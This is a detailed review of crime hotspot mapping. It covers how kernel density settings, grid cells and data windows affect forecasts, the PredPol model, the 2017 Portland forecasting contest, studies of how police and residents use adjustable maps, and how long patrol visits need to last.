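In *Exploring Violent and Property Crime Geographically*, Camacho Doyle, Gerell and Andershed (2021) tested whether police need kernel density estimation (KDE). They divided Malmö, Sweden, into 16,737 squares, each 100 metres wide, and used crimes from earlier years to forecast crime in 2017. They compared a simple count of past crimes in each square with KDE using a quartic kernel and a 100-metre bandwidth. For most crime types, both methods marked the same number of squares, which was the number needed to capture about 30 per cent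 of past crimes using the simple count.

Simple counts and KDE did about equally well, with average PAIs of 40.5 and 39.5 over nine categories of crime. Counts did better for property damage (38.8 against 34.4), while KDE did better for residential burglary (11.1 against 9.8) and had slightly more stable hotspots.

The similarity is not very surprising, because KDE ranks cells much as a simple count would when the bandwidth is no larger than the cells. A cell's density then depends mostly on the crimes inside it. Camacho Doyle and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose the bandwidth with the highest PAI of the six they tried, using violent crime in 2017, the year they were forecasting, which if anything favoured KDE. The result is therefore good evidence that a force wanting small, high-scoring hotspots can do without KDE, but not that counts would produce the same map as KDE with a wide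 bandwidth.

Cell size also matters much more when maps use counts instead of KDE. It made little difference in Newcastle because KDE smoothed over the differences. With Malmö's unsmoothed counts, halving the width of the squares to 50 metres raised the PAI for violent crime from 67 to 237. Most of that rise probably came from marking a smaller area. If the hit rate stayed near 22 per cent, the marked area must have shrunk from about 0.33 to 0.09 per cent of the municipality.

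### How many months of crime to include

Davies, Birks and Smith, in *What are we measuring?*, a set of slides from the Safer Streets project, examine three settings: the areas that the map can mark, the data window (which they call the lookback window) and how often the police update the map. They compare the resulting hotspots on two measures:

- **Concentration** is the area under a curve. The analyst ranks the cells from most crime to least and plots the cumulative share of crime against the cumulative share of cells. The area is 0.5 if every cell has the same amount of crime and approaches 1 if a single cell has all of it.
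- **Stability** is the F1 score, which is twice the number of cells marked on both of two successive maps, divided by the total number of cells marked on each map added together. If each map marks 100 cells and 70 are the same, F1 is 0.7.

Davies and colleagues used three years of public data on violence and sexual offences in West Yorkshire and found that smaller hexagons and shorter time windows gave more concentrated but less stable hotspots. Concentrated hotspots let officers reach more crime in fewer places. Stability matters more for slower work, such as redesigning a street, which is of little use if the hotspot moves before the work is finished.

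However, some of this trade-off would appear even if crime were random. Safer Streets warns that the usual measures find concentration in random data, and the Home Office's knife crime figure has this weakness. Suppose 1,000 crimes a month fall at random on 10,000 equally risky cells. In one month, all of the crime will be in about 950 cells. Over ten months, about 6,300 cells will have at least one crime. The one-month window makes crime look far more concentrated, but the next month's map will mark mostly different cells.

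The same problem can create false trends. Anti-social behaviour in West Yorkshire appears to become more concentrated every winter and less so every summer, but Safer Streets found that this pattern is an illusion. The likely reason is that there are fewer incidents in winter, so chance alone makes them look more concentrated.

Malmö gives an idea of the size of the trade-off. These are the average scores for simple counts when forecasting 2017, with the recapture rate index (RRI) as the measure of stability:

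| Years of crime on the map | PAI | RRI |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 33.1 | 0.44 |
| 2016 | 50.6 | 0.59 |
| 2015–2016 | 44.1 | 0.65 |
| 2012–2016 | 39.6 | 0.74 |

The most recent year alone gave the highest PAI, while all five years together gave the most stable hotspots. PAI may be lower with five years of data partly because the hotspots cover more ground. Chance clusters even out over five years, so it probably takes more squares to capture 30 per cent of past crimes.

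The 2012 map still performed well five years later, when its hotspots had 33 times the city's average density of crime. Older maps of assault remained fairly useful, but those of robbery, theft and arson quickly lost their value. Space-time KDE, which Hu and colleagues tested in Baton Rouge, avoids a sharp cut-off but needs a bandwidth for time.

Davies and colleagues choose the time window to suit the type of police response. In their simulations, they place patrols using six months of data and move them every month, while for problem-oriented policing they use two years of data and keep the same places for at least a year. Based on earlier research, they assume that patrols cut crime in the marked hexagons by 15 per cent and that problem-oriented policing cuts it by 35 per cent.

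The team estimates that if police targeted 420 hexagons across England and Wales, knife crime and anti-social behaviour would each fall nationally by about 2.5 per cent, retail crime by 6 per cent and street crime by 14 per cent. If crime fell by 35 per cent in each hexagon, these estimates imply that the marked hexagons contain about 7 per cent of the country's knife crime, 17 per cent of its retail crime and 40 per cent of its street crime. A map that marks the same number of hexagons is therefore much more useful for some crimes than for others, whatever time window is used.

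### Which mapping method forecasts best?

Chainey and colleagues' 2008 study of Camden and Islington is the usual evidence that KDE forecasts better than other common methods. It compared KDE with counts in grid squares, counts in census areas, and ellipses that a program called STAC draws around clusters of crime. These are the average PAIs for the two dates on which the team tested the maps:

| Method | 1 January 2003 | 13 March 2003 |
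|---|---|---|
| KDE | 2.90 | 3.41 |
| Grid squares, 250 m | 2.00 | 2.34 |
| Census areas | 1.91 | 2.38 |
| Ellipses, 250 m search radius | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| Ellipses, 500 m search radius | 1.24 | 1.52 |

KDE also had the highest average for each of the four types of crime on both dates. But a method's score can depend heavily on its settings. For theft of vehicles on the January date, the ellipses had a PAI of 1.65 with a 250-metre search radius and 0.82 with a 500-metre one. A score below 1 is worse than marking places at random.

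Ned Levine, who wrote the CrimeStat software that the team used to draw the ellipses, disputed the conclusion. According to Swain's *A Comparison of Hotspot Mapping for Crime Prediction*, Levine found it surprising that KDE came first. KDE spreads crime into neighbouring cells, so he expected it to produce larger hotspots, which would have a lower PAI unless they captured proportionately more crime. He also objected that the study left out strong competing methods, including one that groups crimes unusually close together. Pezzuchi, another critic, argued that the comparison was unequal because sorting each map's values into five bands gave each method a different threshold.

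Pezzuchi's objection is hard to answer from the published scores, because the team fixed the size of the marked area only in a separate test of KDE. In that test, hotspots covering 3 per cent of the two boroughs contained 20 per cent of the next month's street crime and 8 per cent of its residential burglaries. This shows that KDE works, but the team would have needed to mark 3 per cent of the boroughs with every method to show that it works best. However, KDE kept its lead across crime types and dates, and Levine's reasoning about larger hotspots doesn't explain why KDE scored so well.

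#### Hotspots by statistical significance

Swain tried to settle the question with 480 experiments on ten techniques, using crime data from London's Metropolitan Police. Some of the techniques used the Gi* statistic, which tests whether a cell and its neighbours have more crime than chance would explain. In its simplest form,

Gi* = (C − m × c) / (s × √(m(N − m)/(N − 1)))

where C is the number of crimes in the cell and its neighbours, m is the number of cells in that group, N is the number of cells on the whole map, and c and s are the mean and standard deviation of the counts in all cells. The result is a z-score, and cells above a chosen level become hotspots.

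Counting crimes in 250-metre squares and then applying Gi* gave the best results, 17 per cent ahead of the next technique on a score that combined the PAI with how well the hotspots kept their density. But Gi* requires a distance within which cells count as neighbours, and Swain used 355 metres for every technique, which on the 250-metre grid reaches the eight squares around each square. The KDE map had cells of 60 by 90 metres, so the same distance took in about 73 of them and smoothed a surface that KDE had already smoothed. The common distance therefore suited the 250-metre squares better than it suited KDE.

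The significance level works as a threshold. Swain required a z-score of at least 3.89, a strict level that accounts for testing more than 1,000 cells at once. The level used in the Baton Rouge test does not make this adjustment.

Local Moran's I, a related statistic, multiplies a cell's difference from the average by its neighbours' differences from the average. It is positive when a high-crime cell has high-crime neighbours and negative when a high-crime cell has low-crime ones, so it can distinguish a high-crime district from an isolated high-crime cell. Like Gi*, it needs a rule for which cells count as neighbours.

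#### Settings in other methods

None of the common alternatives to KDE is free of settings:

| Method | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|
| Counts in grid cells | Cell size, shape and position; data window; threshold |
| Gi* and local Moran's I | The same, with a significance level as the threshold, and the distance or rule that defines neighbours |
| Cluster ellipses | Search radius; minimum number of crimes in a cluster; size of the ellipse in standard deviations; data window |
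| Risk terrain modelling | Which features to include; how far each one's influence reaches; cell size; data window; threshold |
| Self-exciting point process | Cell size and position; how the effect of a crime fades; length of the crime history; number of cells to mark |

Risk terrain modelling starts with features of the landscape, such as bars, bus stops and empty buildings. The software tests which features tend to be near past crimes and combines them into a risk score for each cell. It can mark a place with no recorded crime as high risk if the surroundings resemble those of places with many crimes. The list of features is an important setting because the model can't use a feature that nobody has mapped.

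*Filaments of Crime* (Moews, Argueta and Gieschen, 2019) replaces marked areas with lines along the ridges of a density surface, as a guide to patrol routes. In Chicago, about 94 per cent of crimes in early 2019 happened within a tenth of a mile of the ridges from 2018. That figure means little without the total area of the strips extending a tenth of a mile on each side of the ridges, because enough of these strips would cover most of any city. The ridges also depend on the bandwidth used for the density surface.

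### The model behind PredPol

PredPol's algorithm is a self-exciting point process, which means that each crime temporarily raises the expected rate of further crime. In a version that its founders and other researchers published in 2015, the city is a grid of boxes 150 metres wide. The expected rate of crime in a box at time t is

rate(t) = μ + θω e^(−ω(t − t₁)) + θω e^(−ω(t − t₂)) + …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of earlier crimes in the box. The background rate, μ, is what the box would have without any recent crime. The other two values describe the aftershocks: θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, and ω is how quickly the effect fades.

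Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Right after a burglary, the expected rate rises to 0.03 a day. A week later it is about 0.02, and after two months it is almost back to the background rate.

The software estimates μ for each box, along with θ and ω, from past crimes. It repeatedly calculates how likely each crime is to be part of the background or an aftershock, then updates the three values. This is an advantage over ordinary KDE, in which an analyst usually has to decide how long a crime should count. But people still choose the size of the boxes, the offences to include, the length of the history and the number of boxes to mark. They also decided that the effect of a crime should fade exponentially and stay within its box. A burglary next door therefore adds nothing to a home's estimated risk if it happened across a grid line.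 This makes this version more exposed to the areal unit problem than KDE is.

### The 2017 forecasting contest

In 2017 the National Institute of Justice held a contest to forecast crime in Portland, Oregon. According to *The Real-Time Crime Forecasting Challenge*, one aim was to compare the products that police already used with more innovative methods. Entrants received records of five years of calls to the police and had to submit their forecasts by 28 February, before the test period began. The deadline prevented them from adjusting forecasts after seeing the results, a common weakness of forecasting studies.

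The forecasts covered burglary, street crime, vehicle theft and all calls to the police, over five periods from one week to three months. Each combination of category and period had one prize for the PAI and another for the prediction efficiency index (PEI), which made 40 prizes. *Crime forecasting minority report realized*, an account by the contestant deepsense.ai, puts each at $15,000 in the division for large businesses. Small businesses and students had their own divisions. The PEI is the number of crimes in the marked cells divided by the highest number that could have been captured by marking the same area on the same grid.

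The rules left many settings to the entrants:

- Cells could be rectangles, triangles or hexagons, as long as they were all the same size and shape and formed a regular grid.
- Each cell had to cover between 62,500 and 360,000 square feet. For squares, that means a width of 76 to 183 metres.
- The grid could start anywhere and lie at any angle.
- The hotspots had to cover between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles in total, or about 0.17 to 0.51 per cent of the area that the Portland police serve.

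Mohler and Porter, in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, describe an entry that won nine of the 20 PAI prizes in the large-business division. They used the smallest cells allowed and, judging by their scores, marked close to the smallest total area. They then searched for the cell height, grid position and grid angle that gave the highest PAI on past data. For street crime, the chosen grid had long, narrow cells running from north-east to south-west. Compared with using a fixed grid, rotating the grid raised the PAI from 79 to 85 for street crime and from 13.6 to 18.1 for burglary.

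Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues, the other leading team in the division, aimed for the PEI and won seven prizes for it, as well as two for the PAI. *Scalable high-resolution forecasting of sparse spatiotemporal events with kernel methods* (2018) describes their method, which combined density surfaces from several past periods with a more flexible statistical model. They chose almost every setting, including the bandwidth, the cells and the total area marked, by testing on earlier years. No combination was best throughout. Some of their winning maps used the smallest cells and others the largest, and the marked area ranged from the minimum to the maximum.

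Flaxman and colleagues later checked which choices had improved their forecasts. Their full model scored an average of 0.16 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than KDE with rule-of-thumb settings. Rotating the grid added only 0.029 and changing the dimensions of the cells added 0.019, while the more flexible statistical model added 0.05. They concluded that much of the improvement came from tuning simple methods properly, which means many police forces could get better forecasts without buying a more complex model.

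#### A prize could depend on one burglary

In the first week of the contest, Portland had 20 burglaries. One of Mohler and Porter's models captured one of them and got a PAI of 29.5. If that burglary had happened outside the marked cells, the score would have been zero. Over two weeks, with 41 burglaries, their two models' scores differed by 14.3 points because one model captured one more burglary than the other.

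Over the full three months, their better burglary model captured 8 of 268 burglaries, or 3 per cent. At that rate, a week with 20 burglaries would have an average of 0.6 in the hotspots. More than half of such weeks would have none there, so even a good map would score zero in those weeks.

Flaxman and colleagues found that 44 per cent of the combinations of settings they tried for one-week burglary forecasts scored zero on past data, as did 41 per cent for vehicle theft. They see this as a reason to search thoroughly, but it is also a reason for caution, since the winning combination may have scored best by chance. To check, they used their settings to make forecasts for each of the 13 weeks of the contest. The scores varied a lot from week to week, but there was little sign that the settings had worked only in the first week.

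For common crimes, luck mattered much less. Mohler and Porter's three-month map of street crime captured nearly 15 per cent of incidents (1,253 of 8,480) in about 0.17 per cent of the area. Their two models also had similar scores, about 84 and 87.

#### Rerunning the contest without a fixed grid

Mohler and colleagues later returned to the Portland data and dropped the rule that cells had to form a regular grid. Their new method, CrimeRank, scores many overlapping cells, marks the best one, then keeps adding the next best that doesn't overlap those already marked. For street crime over three months, its PAI was 92, compared with the contest's winning score of 87. The PAI rose to 101 when the cells could also lie at different angles. Many of the new hotspots followed streets that run diagonally across the city.

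These scores are less convincing than those from the contest because the researchers already had the results when they designed the method. The paper also discloses that Mohler co-founded PredPol. Still, the gain from letting the cells vary is to be expected, given the areal unit problem.

In the same paper, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, had a PAI of only 19 for all calls over three months. Mohler and Porter's contest entry in the same category was also a random forest, but it had scored 59. Their entry used a rotated grid and grouped past crimes into different periods. A police force choosing between forecasting products would therefore learn little from knowing which algorithm each one uses.

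## What do police and residents do when they can change the settings?

Most people who rely on a hotspot map never see its settings. In the summer of 2019, Haque and colleagues gave 60 people in Milwaukee a map with some settings they could change and observed how they used it. The study, published in 2024, included 39 residents with no relevant training, 14 "technical participants" with a background in software or data science, and seven people who worked for police departments in the area and had used crime maps before. Residents and technical participants tried different settings, but none of the police officers did.

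### Forty-eight maps of the same crimes

The tool drew a KDE map from public police records. It could show robbery, larceny or motor vehicle theft for any single month from 2012 to 2017. Three menus controlled how it smoothed the crimes:

| Setting | Default | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Normal | Uniform, triangular, Epanechnikov |
| Bandwidth | 0.005 | 0.0025, 0.0075, 0.01 |
| Distance measure | Euclidean (straight line) | Manhattan, Chebyshev |

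The Epanechnikov kernel is dome-shaped, with a weight proportional to 1 − d²/h² at distance d, up to the bandwidth h. With the three menus, users could make 48 maps of the same crimes.

The default map was very smooth. If the bandwidth is in degrees, an ArcGIS user would need a search radius of more than a kilometre to match it. If the tool defined bandwidth as scikit-learn does, only two of the other 15 combinations of kernel and bandwidth produce a smoother map, and the smoothest combination spreads each crime about ten times as far as the least smooth.

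Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers explained the settings and showed participants how to change them, then gave them three maps of increasing difficulty. The clusters were distinct on Map A, had blurred edges on Map B, and ran together on Map C. For each map, participants gave the lowest and highest number of hotspots they thought it showed. They then imagined green circles, each covering the area one police unit could patrol, and estimated how many the city needed. Finally, they placed five circles where they thought patrols would do the most good. A workload survey and an interview followed.

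### Who experimented

The officers kept the default map even when the researchers urged them to try another. Some of the other participants made a game of guessing what a change would do. As the maps became harder to read, residents and technical participants became more likely to change the bandwidth. Changes to the kernel followed no such steady trend, and technical participants were more likely to keep the default kernel on Map C than on Map B.

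Seven officers are too few to show that police in general leave settings alone. If a third of all officers would change a setting when given the chance, about one in 17 groups of seven would include nobody who did. Age may also have played a part. Of the 60 participants, 49 were 30 or younger and more than half were undergraduates, who may be more inclined to try out new software, whatever they think of crime maps. The paper doesn't give ages for each group.

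Haque and colleagues report that residents learned by experimenting that hotspots are estimates that change with the settings, not objective facts. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from observation and interviews. The researchers did not test what participants understood before and after experimenting, and their introduction had already shown participants that different settings produce different maps.

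Residents also found it hard to see what had changed between maps, because each new map replaced the last. A few took screenshots to compare them. Several said they preferred maps with large, clear hotspots, which were easier to read and gave a quick overview of the city. Police managers who reject spiky maps have a similar preference, but the smoothing that makes a map easier to read can also remove real detail.

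### How many hotspots are there?

All three groups counted far more hotspots than the number the researchers treated as correct. These are the average differences:

| Group | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | +8.8 | +13.6 |
| Police officers | +13.4 | +18.3 |
| Technical participants | +15.6 | +21.2 |

In the main text, Haque and colleagues say that officers significantly overestimated the number of hotspots, while residents and technical participants came much closer. But their appendix shows that the technical participants overestimated it most.

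This weakens one of their explanations, that police work and media coverage lead officers to see more crime than there is. That explanation can't explain why software engineers and data scientists counted even more. Both groups had more experience reading maps like these than residents did, so they may have been quicker to pick out separate peaks within a single coloured patch.

The gap between police and everyone else is also small. In their lowest estimates, residents and technical participants as one group overcounted by an average of 10.6 hotspots, about three fewer than the officers. The gap would have disappeared if one of the seven officers had counted 20 fewer hotspots per map. In every group, the average highest estimate was about five above the average lowest, so participants' uncertainty about their own counts was larger than the difference between police and others.

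A density map has no single correct number of hotspots, because the number depends on the settings. In an example town with three crimes at one address (Place A) and six around a park (Place B), a quartic kernel with a bandwidth of 100 metres produces seven separate peaks. A bandwidth of 300 metres produces two, and a high enough threshold leaves only one.

The Milwaukee tool had no threshold, so each participant judged by eye where a hotspot began. Someone who counted every local peak would get a higher number than someone who counted only the darkest patches, and neither would be wrong. The researchers also compared every count for a given map against the same correct value, even though participants could change the settings. A technical participant who narrowed the bandwidth before counting would have seen more peaks and appeared to overcount. The results are better evidence that people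 disagree about what a hotspot is than that any group exaggerates crime.

### Where to put five patrols

Most residents and technical participants spread their five circles across the city so that as many neighbourhoods as possible would see some police. They reasoned that a visible police presence deters crime. Some estimated how long a car would take to get round one circle before they placed the next.

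Officers put their circles closer together and asked for more, saying that five were not enough to cover the hotspots. They wanted several units in a special patrol zone so that an officer who ran into trouble would have help nearby. The paper gives no distances between the circles, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Both arrangements are reasonable answers to the task of using the five units as efficiently as possible. The density map could help with either plan, but it doesn't show how far away an officer's backup should be, and changing the kernel or bandwidth won't add that information. A force that wants to protect its officers as well as deter crime therefore has to account for their safety separately.

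### Were the officers anchored to the default map?

Haque and colleagues concluded that the officers showed a strong anchoring bias, meaning that they relied too heavily on the first map they saw, which was the default. The officers spent a long time on this map and connected its hotspots to streets and junctions they knew. One officer with experience of crime maps was content with the default, reasoning that algorithms are usually designed to "give you some satisfactory outcomes". This officer also thought that the data used to make the map mattered a great deal.

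The workload survey doesn't clearly show that the officers were absorbed in the task and happy with the result. In the survey, NASA-TLX, people rate six kinds of demand, and each rating is weighted by how much that demand contributed to the workload. Officers reported more mental demand on average than the other groups, but their median was lower, so a few officers who found the task hard must have raised the average. Officers and technical participants also had higher performance scores than residents, which the researchers took as a sign of confidence. But in the standard version of the survey, the performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high score means that people think they did badly. The paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. The frustration scores, which are easier to interpret, were low for officers and technical participants but moderate for residents, who disliked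 switching back and forth between maps.

Judging by their comments, the officers may also have left the settings alone because the choices seemed irrelevant. They wanted to see the borders between police districts, the links between different types of crime, and what investigators had learned on the ground, and none of the 48 maps showed these. One officer wondered whether gang crime was high on a particular street because it lay on the border of two districts. The tool had a bar chart of crimes by district, and users could point at a crime to see its district, but the map didn't show the borders. Each map also showed only one type of crime in one month.

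This explains why they left the kernel and distance measure alone better than it explains their choice of bandwidth. Officers were looking for particular junctions on a map that spread each crime over several hundred metres. The narrowest bandwidth would have halved that spread, but none of them tried it. Perhaps, despite the introduction, they didn't realise it would help, or they already knew which junctions they cared about.

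The experiment can't show whether the default settings anchored people's choices, because everyone started with the same ones. A direct test would randomly give some officers a wide-bandwidth map and others a narrow-bandwidth map, then compare where they placed their patrols. If each group's patrols followed the map it was given, that would be good evidence of anchoring. If both groups chose the same junctions, the officers would be relying mainly on what they already knew.

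Haque and colleagues also write that officers used the map to validate their existing knowledge. That sounds more like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, than anchoring. Anchored officers would patrol the areas marked on the default map, so changing the bandwidth could move them to other streets. Officers looking for confirmation would tend to go to the places they already had in mind, and the map would mostly make them more confident.

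### Experiments with computer advice

Two Dutch experiments give some support to the confirmation-bias explanation, although neither let officers change any settings. In *'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), 124 police officers read up to three scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, a mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. The researchers had learned from interviews with other officers which place police would usually consider sensible. They randomly varied whether the system recommended that place and whether it explained its recommendation.

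Officers trusted the advice more when it matched their professional judgement, by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Advice that went against professional judgement still got an average trust score of 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one, both above the middle of the scale. Selten and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that police trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

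The second experiment used a task closer to hotspot mapping. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired Dutch officers and 180 people with no police experience to choose a hotspot for patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose a hotspot, saw an AI assistant's choice, and then gave a final answer. Some saw only the assistant's choice, while others also got an explanation in text, pictures or both.

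No type of explanation made people better at judging when to trust the assistant. Half of the retired officers wrote that they followed their own reasoning before looking at its recommendation. Twelve of the people without police experience said they just accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

On average, the retired officers chose the correct hotspot in four of the eight rounds and the other participants in three. Mehrotra and colleagues assigned the correct answers themselves because, as they acknowledge, nobody can prove which hotspot is right in real life. They made the assistant right in four rounds and the notes right in five, so anyone who always followed the notes would have done better than either group's average. The experiment shows how people weigh two sources of advice, but it can't show whether retired officers are good at finding crime.

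### Analysts keep defaults too

Analysts' habits probably matter more than patrol officers' habits, because analysts usually make the maps. For *Exploring the Impact of (Not) Changing Default Settings in Algorithmic Crime Mapping*, Haque, Weathington and Guha (2019) interviewed 13 professional crime analysts, mostly from the Milwaukee and Chicago areas, and six community organisers. The interviews focused on k-means clustering, a method that divides crimes into a chosen number of groups, each around a central point.

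The analysts had master's degrees and some training in statistics, but they were generally unclear about how their software worked. One used straight-line distance because it was familiar from school and didn't know there were other ways to measure distance. Another kept the default options because most of the alternatives were unfamiliar. People are unlikely to change a setting if they don't know what it does, which is a simpler explanation than anchoring.

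Some defaults came from colleagues instead of software. One analyst chose five clusters because new staff were told that the department always divided the city into five main areas. The analyst described one area as home to the rich and two others as having a lot of gang activity. A division like this may reflect years of useful local knowledge, but the department may also keep using it long after crime has moved.

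The researchers found that such choices could alter the result. K-means starts from an initial set of clusters and gradually adjusts them. Different starting points could divide the city centre in different ways, but the clusters at the northern and southern ends stayed much the same. The interviews show that professionals don't always choose the settings deliberately, though they can't show how often analysts change the bandwidth of a KDE map.

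### What each group asked for

Milwaukee residents said more about the purpose of the maps than about the settings. Some saw the maps as a public resource that could help people choose a home or decide whether to pay for garage parking. Others worried that police would use them to find easy targets for fines, or to justify more stops in poor and Black neighbourhoods. One compared the maps to speed traps, which put officers where they can raise the most money, not necessarily where they can prevent the most harm.

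Residents wanted police to be open about how they used the maps, and they wanted outside oversight of the data. One said officials should need a court order to obtain personal information and should explain who would enter it, where they would keep it and who could see it. *Understanding Law Enforcement and Common Peoples' Perspectives* (Haque, Weathington and colleagues, 2020), an early analysis of the same interviews, found that residents showed little desire to learn how the algorithm worked. They cared more about how police had collected the data, which a menu of kernels would not show them.

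Participants in a later British workshop also emphasised purpose. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 15 police, 11 community representatives and four academics to assess 13 uses of AI. The participants kept returning to whether a tool worked and who would benefit. All three groups that returned a form on hotspot mapping rated it a medium risk, meaning that forces should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. They judged a written description and didn't use a map, so the workshop can't show whether changing the settings would have altered their view.

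Technical participants in Milwaukee focused on the analyst, pointing out that people can adjust or cherry-pick data. One said that even an analyst with a PhD could become narrow-minded if nobody challenged the work. The participants wanted a more collaborative process, with openness about the choices behind a map. This request applies most directly to settings such as the bandwidth, which outsiders can't question unless someone discloses them.

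Officers wanted some interpretation to go with the numbers, as well as district borders and links between crimes. One recalled that an algorithm nobody had ever explained gave predictions that didn't match what officers knew about a neighbourhood. Officers also wanted a way to correct the system. For example, an incident reported as a robbery can keep that label in the data even after it turns out not to be one. Another officer said that callers sometimes report a Black person as suspicious without being able to give a reason, and police still have to respond. Changing the bandwidth would spread these records differently but wouldn't correct them.

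A recent study of another kind of police software suggests that adding familiar working methods can help. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, watched six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency use a tool they had helped to design, which ranks past sexual offences by how likely they are to involve the same offender. Beside the AI's ranking, the analysts could open a table comparing what the offender did in each case, much like the tables they already made by hand. They used the AI's predictions selectively and often checked them against this table. The Milwaukee officers had asked for a familiar way to test the computer's answer but didn't get one. The six analysts were volunteers and specialists who had over an hour for most sessions, so a sergeant planning a shift might not check a map as carefully.

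## What does the choice of settings mean for where patrols go?

The bandwidth and the threshold largely determine how many areas a hotspot map marks and how big they are. Because a force has limited patrol time, these settings also determine how thinly it has to spread its officers.

Suppose a force can spare 60 officer-hours a day for hotspots. One map marks 10 areas, and another, with a lower threshold, marks 40. If officers patrol alone and the force treats every area equally, the day works out like this:

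| | 10 areas | 40 areas |
|---|---|---|
| Officer-hours per area | 6 | 1.5 |
| Number of 15-minute visits per area | 24 | 6 |
| Average time from one visit to the next | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Length of each visit if every area gets 24 | 15 minutes | Under 4 minutes |

These figures don't include travel time. If officers need five minutes to get from one area to the next, 60 hours allow 180 visits instead of 240, and each of the 40 areas gets four or five a day. Patrolling in pairs halves the number of visits.

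Giving every marked area the same patrol time can also mean that a place gets less time when the map ranks it higher. In the example town with three crimes at one address (Place A) and six around a park (Place B), a quartic kernel with a bandwidth of 100 metres and a threshold of 50 crimes per square kilometre marks seven small areas, one at A and six around the park. With a bandwidth of 300 metres and a threshold of 30, the map marks one area at each place. If the force has 14 officer-hours, A gets two of them under the first map and seven under the second. Yet the first map ranks A highest, with a peak density three times that of any area around the park, while the second map ranks it below B. Sharing out the hours by the number of crimes at each place would give A about a third of them under either map.

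The size of the areas matters as much as their number. The 20 maps of Čukarica marked between 1.4 hectares and 2 square kilometres as high risk. With six officer-hours a day, police could keep an officer outside the same few buildings for a quarter of the day in the smallest area, or patrol each square kilometre for three hours in the largest.

### How long a visit has to last

Much of the advice on patrol length goes back to Minneapolis, where researchers observed patrols at 100 hotspots in 1988 and 1989. In *Just Enough Police Presence* (1995), Christopher Koper measured how long each place stayed free of crime and disorder after the police left. A stop had to last about 10 minutes to have a clearly longer effect than driving through. The best length was 11 to 15 minutes, and staying longer brought diminishing returns. According to the National Policing Institute (2015), Koper found that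 the chance of crime or disorder in the next half hour was 15 per cent after a drive-through and 4 per cent after a stop of 10 to 16 minutes.

By this standard, the force with 40 areas can make only six useful visits a day to each. If it tries to visit every area once an hour, the visits become too short to have much more effect than a car driving past.

In a small randomised trial in the West Midlands, fewer, longer patrol visits did better at deterring street crime and anti-social behaviour than nine five-minute visits in a late shift. The researchers had expected the short, frequent visits to deter more, according to the College of Policing's *Do visits or time spent in hot spots matter most*.

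A newer Belgian study, *Short infrequent police stops maximize crime-free time at street segments* (2025), questions the 15-minute standard. Vandeviver and colleagues matched 21,581 GPS-tracked police stops in Antwerp with 45,987 crimes that citizens reported in 2019. Visits of 6 to 15 minutes, once every 24 hours, were associated with the longest crime-free periods, even on the worst streets. But police tend to return most often to streets where they expect trouble, so frequent visits could coincide with short gaps between crimes even if every visit deterred crime. Koper's study has a similar weakness because it did not randomize the length of stops.

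How many areas a force can cover also depends on how long a patrol's effect lasts. In Leicestershire, Nottingham Trent University found that crime fell for 12 hours after a patrol and then returned to its previous level. Barnes, Williams and colleagues, in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, randomly reassigned 15 hotspots each day for 248 days and found that the best gap after a day of patrols was four days. If that holds elsewhere, the force with 40 areas could patrol eight a day for 7.5 hours each, return to each every fifth day, and have much less reason to worry about marking too many areas.

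A 15-minute visit also covers much more of a small hotspot than of a large one. *Fifteen Minutes per Day Keeps the Violence Away* (Bland, Leggetter and colleagues, 2021) tested a daily foot patrol in Bedfordshire hotspots that averaged 2 kilometres by 2 kilometres. A trial in Southend, *Effects of One-a-Day Foot Patrols on Hot Spots of Serious Violence*, used patrols of 15 to 20 minutes in squares 150 metres wide. In 15 minutes, an officer walking at 5 kilometres an hour can go around a Southend square twice but can't walk the length of one side of an average Bedfordshire hotspot, so an officer there still has to choose which streets to visit. *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime* (2024), a review of the research, concludes that patrols in large areas are more effective the more closely police target them at particular places and times.

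### Quiet streets and missed ones

Officers who follow a hotspot map can waste time on a street where nothing would have happened, or fail to patrol a street where crime does happen because the map leaves it out. Lowering the threshold for marking streets as high risk means that patrols miss fewer streets with crime but spend more time on streets without it.

Shreveport, Louisiana, provides real figures. For RAND, Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood (2014) evaluated a forecasting programme there in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*. The police divided the city's districts into cells 400 feet (122 metres) wide and used a statistical model to estimate each cell's chance of at least one property crime in the coming month. Cells with a chance of 60 per cent or more were red, and those between 40 and 60 per cent were orange. Before the experiment, the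 police checked the model against crimes from the second half of 2011:

| Cells on the patrol map | Share of property crimes inside | Chance that a marked cell had a crime that month |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 25% | 25% |
| Red and orange | 48% | 20% |

Adding the orange cells nearly doubled the share of crime that fell in marked cells, and a marked cell was only slightly less likely to contain any crime. On these figures, the lower threshold seems worth using if the force has enough officers. But in a typical month three-quarters of the red cells had no property crime, although the model had given each at least a 60 per cent chance of some.

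Many of the crimes outside the red cells happened close to one. Counting crimes within 400 feet of a red cell raised the share of crimes captured from 25 to 49 per cent. An officer visible from the next block may deter some of those nearby crimes.

Once patrols begin, the errors become harder to recognise, because a marked street may be quiet thanks to the officers.

### Maps for this week and maps for next year

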